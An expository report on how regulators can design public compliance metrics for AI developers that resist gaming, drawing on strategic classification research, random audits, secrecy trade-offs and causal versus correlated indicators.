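# Compliance Metrics for AI Developers That Stay Informative When Fully Public

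## What a public compliance metric is and how a developer can respond to it

A compliance metric is a number, or a pass/fail result, used to judge whether a company meets a safety obligation. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually called developers, already face several, including scores on safety tests, published safety policies, incident reports, and the amount of computing used to train a model. Each stands in for something outsiders cannot see directly, so a developer that knows how the score is computed can improve it without changing what it stands in for. Can a metric stay informative once the developer knows exactly how it works?

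A hypothetical regulator publishes a safety score out of 100, with a pass mark of 70. A developer gets 30 points for having a published safety policy, up to 40 for the share of 1,000 harmful test requests that its model refuses, and up to 30 for the share of its safety incidents that it reports. One developer has no policy (0 points), its model refuses 700 of the requests (28 points), and it reported 20 of last year's 40 incidents (15 points). It scores 43, so it needs 27 more points to pass.

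Its staff could write a policy for $60,000 and earn 30 points, whether or not anyone at the company follows it. They could spend $120,000 training the model to refuse exactly the 1,000 requests on the regulator's list, which would earn 12 points. They could narrow the company's definition of an incident so that the 20 unreported events no longer count, which would earn 15 points at almost no cost. Or they could spend $6 million making the model refuse harmful requests in general, including ones nobody has written down yet, and earn the same 12 points as for the listed requests.

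Training on the list is gaming because it raises the score without changing actual safety. The $6 million project is improvement because it raises the score by raising actual safety. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) makes the same distinction. Someone who takes up regular exercise improves a health score honestly, while someone who straps the fitness tracker to the dog is gaming it. Under the paper's definition, gaming must be intentional but need not be malicious. The written policy earns the same 30 points whether it is gaming or improvement. It is improvement if engineers change what they do because of it, and gaming if they don't.

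Gaming cost is what a developer must spend to raise its score by one point without improving. In this example, it is $2,000 for the policy, $10,000 for the test and close to nothing for the incidents. Real improvement on the test costs $500,000 a point. A developer that cares only about passing will buy the policy and stop at a score of 73.

A metric is informative if learning a developer's score should make an observer's beliefs about its actual safety more accurate. Suppose that five of ten developers are safe. Before the regulator publishes its formula, four of the safe developers and one of the unsafe ones pass, so a pass raises an observer's estimate that a developer is safe from 50% to 80%. If publication lets every developer pass easily, all ten will, and a pass leaves the estimate at 50%. But a metric can remain useful despite some gaming. If gaming takes enough effort that only two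 of the unsafe developers do it, while all five safe ones pass, then a pass raises the estimate to 71%, and a failure shows that a developer is unsafe.

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) points out that a signal works when it is easy to send for those who have the quality in question and hard for those who lack it. Making a metric hard to game is therefore not enough to keep it informative. For example, a $10 million filing fee would be expensive for every developer and would reveal nothing about safety.

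Bambauer and Zarsky sort gaming into four types, each of which has a counterpart in AI. In avoidance, a developer stays outside the metric, for instance by training a model with slightly less computing than the amount at which a rule begins to apply. In altered conduct, the developer makes a real change that improves only its score, such as training on the listed requests. Altered input is false reporting, and their example is the Volkswagen software that misstated emissions during inspections. In obfuscation, a developer could report thousands of trivial faults so that nobody finds the serious ones.

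Cofone and Strandburg think altered conduct is the only one of these worth much concern, partly because a careful decision-maker takes its data from third parties. That is a fair description of a bank assessing a loan applicant, but it fits AI developers badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on how responsibly they approach the risks of their systems. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assign those grades across 37 indicators, largely from public policies, research, reporting and the companies' own disclosures, along with a survey that five of the nine completed. When so much of the evidence comes from the company being graded, it can still report falsely or selectively until someone inspects its records.

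### Levels of disclosure

"Publishing the metric" can mean several different things.

| What the developer knows | In the example | What it can do with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| That a metric exists | The regulator scores safety somehow | Improve, or look good, in general |
| The indicators | Policy, test, incident reports | Neglect whatever is not on the list |
| The weights and threshold | 30, 40 and 30 points; pass at 70 | Buy the cheapest points and stop at 70 |
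| The test items | The 1,000 requests | Train on them |
| The results | Every developer's scores | Copy whatever worked for rivals |

Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing only part of the rule. Banks and credit bureaus tell people which features count but not their exact weights, and an applicant who doesn't know how the features combine will find the rule hard to game even if each feature is easy to change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes a more delicate version in which the rule-setter releases enough information for qualified parties to pass but too little for unqualified ones to game the rule.

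With three indicators, hiding the weights achieves very little. Improving any indicator always helps, so the developer lacks only the best order in which to improve them. Even that can be worked out if the results are published. If the total is a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃, then the indicator values and totals of three developers give three equations in three unknown weights, which anyone can solve unless the equations are redundant. Releasing the test items matters much more, because the developer can then prepare for a finite list of items instead of improving a general skill.

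A metric is fully public when the developer knows the indicators, weights, threshold and test items before it acts. Under a public rule with a secret draw, the regulator publishes the whole procedure but picks at random which items or records it will check, and reveals the choice only afterwards. The US Federal Election Commission used this method after the 1976 elections. Its auditors could not examine every campaign for the House of Representatives, so they had a computer pick 10 percent of the seats at random, according to The Regulatory Review's *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance* (2019). Even a campaign that knew the rule could not predict whether it would be audited.

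People often call both arrangements "transparent", but evidence about one may not apply to the other. A metric with a secret draw may resist gaming only because the draw is secret, so we can't infer that a metric whose items everyone has seen would resist it too. A secret draw also requires multiple items to sample from. The regulator in the example could sample test requests or incident files, but there is only one safety policy. The pool must also be large relative to the resources of whoever is trying to game the metric. Education Next's *Why Not Have Open Tests?* proposes publishing an entire bank of exam questions and giving each pupil a random selection, which is sensible if memorising the bank is harder for a pupil than learning the subject. But a developer can easily train a model on a hundred thousand published questions.

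People selected by a random draw may wonder whether the rule chose them or an official singled them out, a worry Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) raise in *Accountable Algorithms*. Their remedy is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The official publishes a short code that reveals nothing about a secret value but makes it practically impossible to change that value later. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes how this would work for airport searches. In the morning the agency seals a random number R. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number S, and R + S becomes the key for the day. A published function of the key and a traveller's name determines whether the traveller is searched. In the evening the agency reveals R so that anyone can redo the calculation. Travellers cannot predict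 the result because they don't know R, and the agency cannot rig it because it sealed R before the dice were rolled. A regulator could use the same method to choose which incident files to inspect.

### Goodhart's law and its limit

The worry about targeted measures is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on leading developers, uses the term for cases where metrics become compliance targets and actors optimise for those targets instead of the outcomes behind them. The social scientist Donald Campbell published a similar statement in 1976, which Kaufmann quotes in connection with school tests. Campbell added that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

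Neither statement identifies which measures will fail, how fast, or how much information will survive. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco claim that all metrics decay under sufficient optimisation pressure, and they want every major evaluation framework to carry an expiry date. The word "sufficient" makes the claim hard to test, because whenever a metric holds up, anyone can say the pressure was too low. Their main AI example is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which disclosed that several standard tests had inadvertently got into the training data. Those scores lost some of their meaning without anybody trying to cheat, which is a reason to worry about published test items even when developers are honest.

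Cofone and Strandburg come close to the opposite view. They argue that disclosure does harm only if the party can change the indicator, finds the change worthwhile (often for several indicators at once), learns something from the disclosure that was not already obvious, and does not become more deserving in the process. Canadian banks publish how they assess mortgage risk, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming of it because income, employment and liquid assets are hard to fake, though this is their impression and not a measurement. They also mostly consider people applying for loans or parole. An AI developer has engineers, lawyers and a great deal to gain, so it will find more strategies worthwhile. Still, their list replaces a slogan with specific questions about a given indicator, and the incident share in the example does badly on all of them.

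### The dispute over secrecy

Fair notice is the oldest argument for disclosure. In *Debra P. v. Turlington*, a case that ran from 1979 to 1984, Florida pupils objected that a test which could cost them their diplomas covered material they had not had an adequate chance to learn. *Teaching to the test*, published by Nonpartisan Education Review, reports that the court barred Florida from withholding diplomas over the test for four years or more, until pupils had been through a curriculum that matched it. A developer that faces penalties can make the same complaint about standards it never saw. The principle covers only the standards, since nobody thought the pupils should have seen the exam questions in advance.

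Disclosure also lets the public check the regulator. Cofone and Strandburg note that officials and firms can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide bias, carelessness or a badly designed rule, and outsiders cannot refute the excuse without seeing the rule. Published results also let the public compare developers. The AI Safety Index relies on this, since the Future of Life Institute wants visible, comparable practices to create reputational pressure. People can also improve by learning what a rule rewards. Those who learn that paying debts on time raises their credit score, and therefore pay on time, become better borrowers.

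People may also work out a secret rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, describe a crowdsourced attempt to reconstruct the formula of SCHUFA, the German credit scorer, from data donated by the public. They also show that partial secrecy can hurt the decision-maker. Their "price of opacity" is the decision-maker's error rate when applicants respond to their own guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. For example, a bank might set its bar a little high because it expects all applicants to adjust their applications to clear it. Applicants who guess the bar slightly wrong make the wrong adjustments, and the bank rejects people it would otherwise have accepted, some of whom would have repaid. Because adjusted applications cluster near the bar, a small error in the guess can affect many of them. The price of opacity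 was large in some of their experiments, but they also found cases where it was negative, meaning that secrecy reduced errors.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar result for parties who see only past rules, like students who know last year's admission cutoff. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long the parties remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, that is up to ten times as many mistakes. Both papers compare a hidden rule with a revealed one, for a stream or crowd of applicants whose guesses the decision-maker cannot foresee. They give a regulator good reason to publish its formula, but offer little guidance on whether to publish its test questions.

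The case for secrecy is strongest there. Kroll and colleagues favour accountability, but accept that the selection of tax returns for audit may have to stay partly secret so that cheats can't plan around it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams with speed traps and finds that the best policy depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring. Suppose a developer's systems have 1,000 weaknesses that cost $10,000 each to fix, and the regulator has time to check 100. If the fine is $200,000 for each unfixed weakness the regulator finds, and the choice of 100 is secret, leaving a weakness unfixed costs $20,000 on average, so the developer fixes all 1,000. If the regulator announced the 100 in advance, the developer would fix only those, and its perfect score would not reflect the other 900. But if the fine is $50,000, leaving a weakness unfixed under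 secrecy costs only $5,000 on average, so the developer fixes nothing, whereas an announced list would still lead it to fix 100.

So keeping the items secret works better than disclosing them when penalties are heavy relative to the cost of real improvement, and worse when penalties are light. Here too, the regulator keeps only the draw secret. The developer knows the rule, the fine and the odds, and must know them to be deterred. Because the good arguments for disclosure mostly concern the rule and those for secrecy mostly concern the draw, they favour a public rule with a secret draw wherever there is something to draw from. An indicator such as a published policy has nothing to draw from, so a secret draw cannot help if the indicator stops being informative when fully public.

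### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can establish that a published rule must fail, or must hold up, given certain gaming costs and certain options for the developer, but it cannot determine what those costs are. Simulation can test a particular design against gaming. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a simulated online platform improves its safety score by recommending equivalent versions of the same harmful content. A simulated platform tries only the tricks its programmers gave it, so a metric's failure in simulation is more informative than its success. A randomized field experiment can isolate how publishing a formula affects people who want to beat it, but the size of the effect may not be the same for companies with legal departments.

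Powerful organisations with a lot at stake have faced published tests in banking, welfare and car emissions for years, but that record has no control group and leaves out gaming that nobody has caught. Public AI scorecards cover AI developers themselves, but there are few developers to compare and usually no independent measure of safety to check the scores against. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the Future of Life Institute's scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, so a higher grade alone cannot show whether a company improved or gamed the index. Laws and proposals specify which indicators developers must meet and how much of the scoring they see beforehand, but legal texts cannot establish whether those indicators track safety.

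## Theory: setting a rule that allows for gaming

Strategic classification studies scoring rules applied to parties who know the rule and alter what it measures. Its standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But parents who learn this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Since the school can't count on keeping its rule secret, Hardt and colleagues look for a rule that still works when everyone knows it and responds to it.

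### The model

The regulator moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which assigns a pass (+1) or a fail (−1) to every possible set of indicator values. A developer whose true values are *x* then chooses which values *y* to show. Showing *y* costs it *c*(*x*, *y*), and showing the truth costs nothing. The developer picks the *y* that maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Turning a fail into a pass is worth 1 − (−1) = 2. A developer that would fail on its true values will therefore game if it can reach a passing set of values for less than 2, and otherwise it changes nothing. If Δ(*x*) stands for the values it ends up showing, the regulator's payoff is

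Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))],

where *h*(*x*) is the correct verdict on the true values. In words, the payoff is the share of developers that get the verdict they deserved before they altered anything. Every alteration counts as gaming, because *h* depends only on *x*. Since the regulator commits to its rule in advance, it can predict the response to each candidate rule and publish the one that performs best after developers have responded.

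Suppose there is one indicator, a safety level from 0 to 100, and a developer is safe if its true level is at least 60. Passing is worth $10 million, and gaming costs $1 million per point. If the regulator publishes a threshold of 60, every developer at 50 or above can reach it for $10 million or less, so those between 50 and 59 pass without being safe. If the regulator publishes 70, a developer at 59 would have to spend $11 million to gain $10 million, so it fails, while a developer at 60 spends $10 million and passes. The threshold of 70 passes all the safe developers and no others, even though every developer knows the threshold and many game the indicator.

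The developer at exactly 60 only breaks even by gaming the metric, and the example assumes that it does so. Hardt and colleagues assume that a party in this position does not game, in which case a threshold of 69.5 would produce the same result if levels are whole numbers.

The regulator's calculation is

published threshold = true standard + (value of passing ÷ gaming cost per point).

The pass mark stays informative, but the score loses detail. Every developer with a true level between 60 and 70 shows a score of 70, so an observer can no longer tell a 61 from a 69.

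The threshold must also fit on the scale. If gaming cost only 0.2 per point, a developer could afford to fake 50 points, and the threshold would have to be 110 out of 100. Even if the regulator demanded a perfect score, every developer with a true score of 50 or above could reach it. The method therefore works only if gaming is expensive relative to the prize, which rules out indicators that cost almost nothing to fake, such as the share of incidents reported.

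### Several indicators

Hardt and colleagues extend the method to many indicators when costs are separable, which means they have the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

In the simplest case, every set of indicator values has a price, and a party that changes its values pays the difference, or nothing if the new values are cheaper. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Moving between two sets of values with the same price is free, so the regulator gains nothing by passing one and failing the other. The regulator can therefore rank all sets of values by price and only has to choose a cutoff. The paper's algorithm takes a sample of parties whose correct verdicts are known, counts the errors each possible cutoff would produce after gaming, and keeps the cutoff with the fewest. With a large enough sample, the resulting rule comes as close to the best possible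 public rule as the regulator likes.

The weights should therefore follow gaming costs, even where another indicator predicts safety better. In the previous section's example, a test point costs five times as much to fake as a policy point. If those costs were constant, the best rule of this kind would give test points five times the weight of policy points and ignore incidents, however well incident rates predict safety among honest developers.

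If the indicator that is expensive to fake has little to do with safety, even the best public rule the algorithm can find may be a bad one. The separable formula also lets a party offset the expense of raising one indicator by giving up something of equal value on another. That is reasonable for a spammer deciding which profitable features of a message to sacrifice, but it fits AI developers less well, since a company that abandons its safety policy doesn't recover what it spent on it.

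With other kinds of cost, the best rule can be very hard to find. Hardt and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when costs behave like distances, meaning that a change costs the same in both directions and making it in steps never costs less than making it directly. NP-hard problems have no known method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. The proof applies even if the regulator knows every cost and every developer's true safety. It uses only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5, just below and just above the prize of 2, so the difficulty comes from who can imitate whom. If the regulator passes one set of values, it also passes every developer that can fake that set, some safe and some unsafe, so it cannot decide on each set separately.

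This hardly matters for a small scheme. With 20 possible sets of indicator values, there are about a million pass/fail rules, and a computer can try them all. With 100, there are about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. But the proof covers only rules that are very nearly optimal, so a regulator may still be able to quickly find one that is a few percentage points worse than the best.

### Who pays for the higher threshold

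With a threshold of 70, the safe developers between 60 and 70 have to spend money to prove they are safe, without becoming any safer. The developer at 60 spends as much as passing is worth, so it ends up no better off than if it had failed.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the least they would have to spend in order to pass:

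burden(*f*) = E[min *c*(*x*, *y*) over all *y* with *f*(*y*) = pass | *x* deserves to pass].

Suppose ten developers have true levels of 40, 48, 52, 56, 59, 60, 65, 70, 80 and 90, so the last five are safe. Each threshold has the following effects.

| Published threshold | Lowest true level that passes | Unsafe developers that pass | Safe developers that fail | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
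| 60 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 68 | 58 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 75 | 65 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Milli and colleagues prove this pattern is general, provided that looking more deserving takes more effort or money. As the threshold rises, accuracy climbs to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any rule more accurate than the naive one, which a regulator would choose if nobody gamed, must also impose a larger burden. Thresholds above the peak, such as 75 in the table, are less accurate and more burdensome than the threshold at the peak. Milli and colleagues think the right choice usually lies between the naive threshold and the most accurate one, and they criticise earlier work for considering only the institution's accuracy.

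Their main example is consumer credit, where even creditworthy people open extra credit lines to improve their scores. The case for setting the threshold below the most accurate one seems weaker for AI developers, because passing one unsafe developer could do far more damage than wrongly approving a loan, and the companies that bear the burden also profit from passing. The case is stronger for small developers, because the same spending takes up a larger share of their budgets.

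### Hiding the threshold

A regulator might hope to avoid this waste by keeping the threshold secret. The price of opacity, introduced in the previous section, measures what that does to accuracy. If *f* is the actual rule and *f̂* is what developers believe it to be, the price is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where the second term in each bracket is the rule that developers respond to.

Suppose the regulator sets a secret threshold of 70 and developers believe it is 68. Those with true levels from 58 to 67 spend effort raising their scores to 68 and fail. Those at 68 and 69 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail. Every safe developer between 60 and 69 therefore fails because of a two-point mistake, and a half-point mistake would have had the same result. Guessing too high does less damage. If developers believe the threshold is 72, those at 60 and 61 think passing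 isn't worth the effort and don't try, while those from 62 to 71 spend more effort than they need to but pass.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that every party whose result changes in this way would have passed under the public rule and fails under the secret one. In their model, secrecy therefore acts like a stricter rule, and how much stricter depends on the parties' mistakes. It improves accuracy only if most of those it turns away are unsafe. If the secret threshold were 60 and developers believed it was 58, no unsafe developer would pass and no safe developer would spend anything on gaming. But if they believed it was 62, every unsafe developer from 52 to 59 would pass. A regulator that relies on secrecy needs developers to underestimate the threshold.

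Ghalme and colleagues also give a condition under which secrecy must do harm. Let *E* be the set of parties whose result changes, *f*\* the best possible public rule, and ε₁ the amount by which the regulator's own rule, made public, has a higher error rate than *f*\*. The price of opacity is positive whenever

Pr[*x* is in *E*] > 2 err(*f*\*, *f*\*) + 2ε₁.

When secrecy changes a result, it either corrects a mistake or creates one. The regulator's public rule misjudges a share err(*f*\*, *f*\*) + ε₁ of all parties, so secrecy can correct at most that share. If secrecy changes more than twice that share of results, most of the changes must be new mistakes. For example, if the public rule misjudges 5% of developers, secrecy does harm whenever wrong guesses change the results of more than 10%.

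To see how much secrecy could raise the error rate, Ghalme and colleagues simulated a population with normally distributed scores, in which each party guessed the rule from a sample of other parties' results. With tiny samples, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. With samples of 100 or more, the guesses were almost exactly right, but the increase was still about 30 points. The increases were this large partly because about 48% of the simulated population deserved to pass but had to game to do so, and a slightly low guess could make them all fail.

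In a test on 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper, secrecy raised the error rate by a smaller amount, which fell from about 9 percentage points to about 4 as applicants saw more examples. The applications were real, but a computer simulated how people would change them, and the "correct" verdicts were Prosper's own risk ratings. The study therefore shows that small errors in guessing the rule can matter with realistic data, but it doesn't measure how actual applicants behave. In one simulated case, the lender would have approved an applicant on her true details. Almost everyone she knew on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was refused too. Secrecy favors applicants with well-informed friends, and large AI developers would probably be better informed than small ones.

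### Hiding the rule year after year

A regulator that judges developers repeatedly can learn from its errors and revise the rule. But Shao and colleagues found that hiding the current rule can multiply the regulator's mistakes, as the previous section explained.

The extra mistakes come from developers preparing for rules that no longer apply. Suppose the regulator has judged developers on indicator A for many years, discovers that indicator B is better, and switches without announcing it. Safe developers could satisfy either indicator but have the resources to prepare for only one. If γ, which measures how long developers remember old rules, is 0.9, the new rule takes seven rounds to make up more than half of their weighted memory. During those rounds, they keep preparing for A and failing. If the regulator had announced the change, they would have prepared for B immediately.

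Secrecy also makes it harder for the regulator to learn from its mistakes. Under a public rule, a developer that cannot pass has no reason to alter anything, so when the regulator wrongly fails a developer, it sees that developer's true values and can correct the rule. Under a secret rule, developers have to guess, and may alter their values and fail anyway. The regulator then sees only the altered values, which many different developers could have produced. Shao and colleagues show that this can multiply the regulator's mistakes by the number of true profiles that could produce the same displayed profile. If developers also keep experimenting with different responses, as some standard learning methods do, the regulator may go on making mistakes forever.

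These are worst cases, in which developers arrive in whatever order causes the most trouble. Shao and colleagues also assume that a perfect rule exists and that the regulator chooses its rules without randomness.

### Random and partly disclosed rules

In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024), the regulator chooses among several rules at random and publishes the odds for each round. It can draw the rule and announce it before developers respond, or draw it afterward. Waiting might seem better, because developers can't prepare for a rule that hasn't been drawn.

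Announcing the draw early helps the regulator. If it waits, it can make at least *d*/4 times as many mistakes as the best single rule, where *d* is the largest number of other profiles that any one profile can imitate. If it announces the draw first, the mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single rule grow roughly in proportion to *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, at least when nobody chooses the sequence of developers in reaction to its decisions. Ignoring constants, that is 100 extra mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 10,000 in a million, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that the regulator and the developers are not complete opponents, since both gain when a safe developer manages to pass.

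Their algorithm also has the regulator announce, in a few randomly chosen rounds, that everyone will pass. Developers then have no reason to game, so the regulator sees their true values and can work out how every candidate rule would have performed. A lender could afford to approve a few bad loans for this purpose, but a regulator could hardly approve every AI model that arrived on a certain day. It might get similar information by promising that a particular test will have no consequences.

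Drawing test items in secret can still give developers a reason to fix every weakness. Secrecy has no such benefit in Ahmadi and colleagues' model because nobody in the model can fix anything.

Randomness can also remove the reason to game. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, who found that with a single indicator a random rule can improve accuracy, and that under the best such rule parties do better if they don't change their values. In the ten-developer example, the regulator could raise the chance of passing steadily from zero at a score of 54 to 100% at 66. An extra point would cost 1 and raise the chance of passing by a twelfth, which is worth only 0.83, so nobody would game. The rule would produce about 1.2 wrong verdicts on average, compared with three under a threshold of 60. But a safe developer at 60 would fail half the time by chance, which would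 be hard to defend in court.

A decision-maker can also disclose its rule only partially. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the decision-maker publishes a set of possible rules and privately chooses one, while a regulator limits how large or varied the set may be. For instance, an employer announces that its interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one must prepare for both to be sure of passing, and some will find that too much work. An AI regulator could similarly announce that it will test a model's resistance to misuse in either cyberattacks or biology.

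Hikri and Rosenfeld find that an intermediate amount of ambiguity is generally best. Each rule added to the set discourages more gaming by both safe and unsafe parties, so adding rules helps only while most of those discouraged are unsafe. Being vague only about the threshold achieves little. If the regulator in the 60/70 example announced a threshold "somewhere between 60 and 70", cautious developers would aim for 70, just as if it had published 70.

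These results depend on parties being cautious and gaming only when they are sure to pass under every rule in the set. A company that can retake the test after failing might game without that certainty. Hikri and Rosenfeld's experiments cannot show whether real companies are this cautious, because they simulated the parties' behaviour.

### How well AI developers fit the model

To publish the right threshold, a regulator has to know how much passing is worth to developers and how much gaming costs them. In the 60/70 example, if gaming costs 0.5 per point instead of 1, developers can afford to fake 20 points, and all the unsafe developers with true scores from 50 to 59 pass. If it costs 2 per point, they can afford to fake only 5, and safe developers with true scores from 60 to 64 fail. For AI developers, both figures are uncertain and change quickly. Passing could be worth very little for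 a model that is about to be replaced, or billions for one that a company's whole business depends on.

Rough estimates of gaming costs may be good enough for some purposes. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong costs, then simulated how spammers would respond to the true ones. It still beat a standard classifier, even when the spammers altered their tips only slightly. However, the standard classifier was a low bar because it made no allowance for gaming, and the "true" costs were themselves rough guesses. A regulator could also try to estimate gaming costs from behaviour, as researchers did in the Kenyan field experiment.

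Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, examine a regulator that doesn't know what each party can fake. When the regulator sees each party's true values before choosing the rule for it, and parties can change their reported values by any amount up to a personal limit, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. For gaming that doesn't follow this pattern, mistakes can grow in direct proportion to the number of rules, even with the same information. With 1,000 candidate rules, that is roughly ten mistakes versus a thousand. They compare the regulator to a teacher who knows her pupils' abilities from class but has to grade them on homework they may have had help with. An AI regulator could gain similar knowledge by placing inspectors inside companies, but it would then have less need for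 a metric.

The example also assumes that every developer faces the same gaming cost. If costs differ, there may be no single threshold that separates safe developers from unsafe ones. A later section covers this problem.

The model also treats a developer's true safety as fixed. This makes the model too pessimistic when developers respond to a rule by becoming safer, and too optimistic when gaming diverts money and engineers from safety work. A developer whose true safety is 60 might fall below 60 by the time it passes if it uses its safety budget to gain the ten extra points through gaming.

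The biggest mismatch between Hardt and colleagues' theorem and AI regulation is the number of parties. The theorem is about large populations, and the regulator learns the rule from parties whose true status it knows. By their formula, a sample of about 400,000 is enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a rule within ten percentage points of the best one, though far fewer would usually be enough. But the AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and nobody has independently established how safe any of them is. A regulator of AI developers could not learn its threshold from past cases, and would have to set it from engineering judgement about what is hard to fake.

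These companies also hire from the same pool of staff, read the same research and can copy whatever worked for a rival, so if one underestimates a hidden threshold, the others may well do the same. In a large population, mistaken guesses in both directions partly offset each other, but a mistake shared by these companies could fail every safe company near the threshold at once. However, a regulator with nine companies can ask each what it believes the rule to be. Ghalme and colleagues show that a regulator that can predict the guesses can allow for them when it chooses its rule, much as it would if the rule were public. But companies would have a reason to lie if they knew why the regulator was asking.

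## Theory: measuring causes of safety instead of signs of it

The basic model in the previous section treats true safety as fixed. Whether a published rule can also make developers safer depends largely on what it measures. Changing a causal indicator changes true safety. A correlated indicator accompanies safety but does not produce it. Both kinds may predict safety equally well before developers respond to a rule.

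In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) consider an employer that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. The employer's records might show that people who contribute more are better engineers, either because contributing builds skill or because skilled people are more likely to contribute. In a causal graph (a diagram of what influences what), the arrow runs from contributions to skill in the first case and from skill to contributions in the second. The records can look the same in both cases. But if the employer announces that contributions count and applicants start making more of them, the applicants become better engineers only in the first case.

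Miller and colleagues treat a response to a rule as an intervention: someone sets one variable in the graph to a new value, everything downstream of it adjusts, and everything upstream stays as it was. A change that raises the score can therefore be improvement only if the outcome is downstream of it. For a rule *f* as a whole, they define

improvement(*f*) = average outcome after people respond to *f* − average outcome without *f*.

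If the result is positive, the rule induces improvement. Otherwise it induces gaming.

### Policy length and repaired flaws

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two indicators: the page count of a developer's published safety policy, and the share of flaws found by outside researchers that the developer has fixed. Among developers not yet judged on either, both indicators correlate with safety.

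In the causal graph, management's concern for safety affects both policy length and repairs, because concerned managers write more down and fix more flaws. Repairs improve safety, since nobody can exploit a flaw that no longer exists, but policy length has no effect on it. If the regulator awards points for length, a developer can raise its score by paying a law firm to turn 20 pages into 60. The extra pages don't change management's concern or the number of repairs, so the developer is no safer. If the regulator awards points for repairs instead, the developer has a reason to remove flaws, which makes it safer.

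But a developer can also raise the share of flaws it fixes without doing much for safety. Suppose outsiders report 100 flaws, 80 minor and 20 serious.

| What the developer does | Cost | Share recorded as fixed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the 80 minor flaws | $800,000 | 80% | 5% |
| Fixes the 20 serious flaws | $10 million | 20% | 95% |
| Blocks only the exact prompts in all 100 reports | $100,000 | 100% | Almost none |

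Fixing the easy flaws first removes 5% of the risk, so it is not pure gaming, and by Miller and colleagues' definition the rule has induced improvement. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in medicine. Diet and cholesterol both affect the risk of heart disease, so a drug that lowers cholesterol reduces that risk. A doctor may still prefer the patient to eat better, which also lowers cholesterol and avoids the drug's side effects. An indicator can therefore be causal and still reward the wrong kind of improvement. The regulator could weight each flaw by its severity, so that the minor repairs earn 5 points and the serious ones 95, but it would then need someone other than the developer to rate severity.

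Removing a flaw makes a developer safer, but a record of its removal is only a sign that this has happened. A developer could block the exact prompts in a report and record the flaw as removed, though variations of the attack might still work. It could also raise its share of reports closed by discouraging researchers from reporting flaws that are hard to fix. The regulator could detect false repairs by retesting a random sample of closed reports with new variations of each attack. The sampling rule would be public, but the selection would be secret. Retesting would not recover the reports that researchers never filed.

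### Why the designer needs causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that induce improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. A regulator therefore can't count on skipping the graph and finding a good rule by analysing enough data.

The proof uses a hypothetical machine that takes data on any set of variables, along with the cost of changing each one, and either produces a rule that induces improvement or reports that no such rule exists. Suppose two variables, A and B, are linked, but nobody knows which affects the other. We can ask the machine for a rule that improves B, specifying that changing A is free and changing anything else costs more than any reward. If A affects B, some change in A raises B, so the machine will find a rule that induces that change. If B affects A, no change in A can affect B, so the machine will report that no rule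 exists. Each link takes one query, so finding every direction in a graph with 15 links takes 15 queries.

Observational data cannot in general settle the direction of causation, however much of it there is. No machine can design good rules from such data alone, so the designer has to get causal knowledge from another source.

The proof assumes that we know which variables are linked but not the direction of each link, and that the graph includes every common cause, such as management's concern in the example. It also assumes that wherever an arrow runs from A to B, some change in A raises B on average. This can fail if changing A raises B in some cases and lowers it equally in others.

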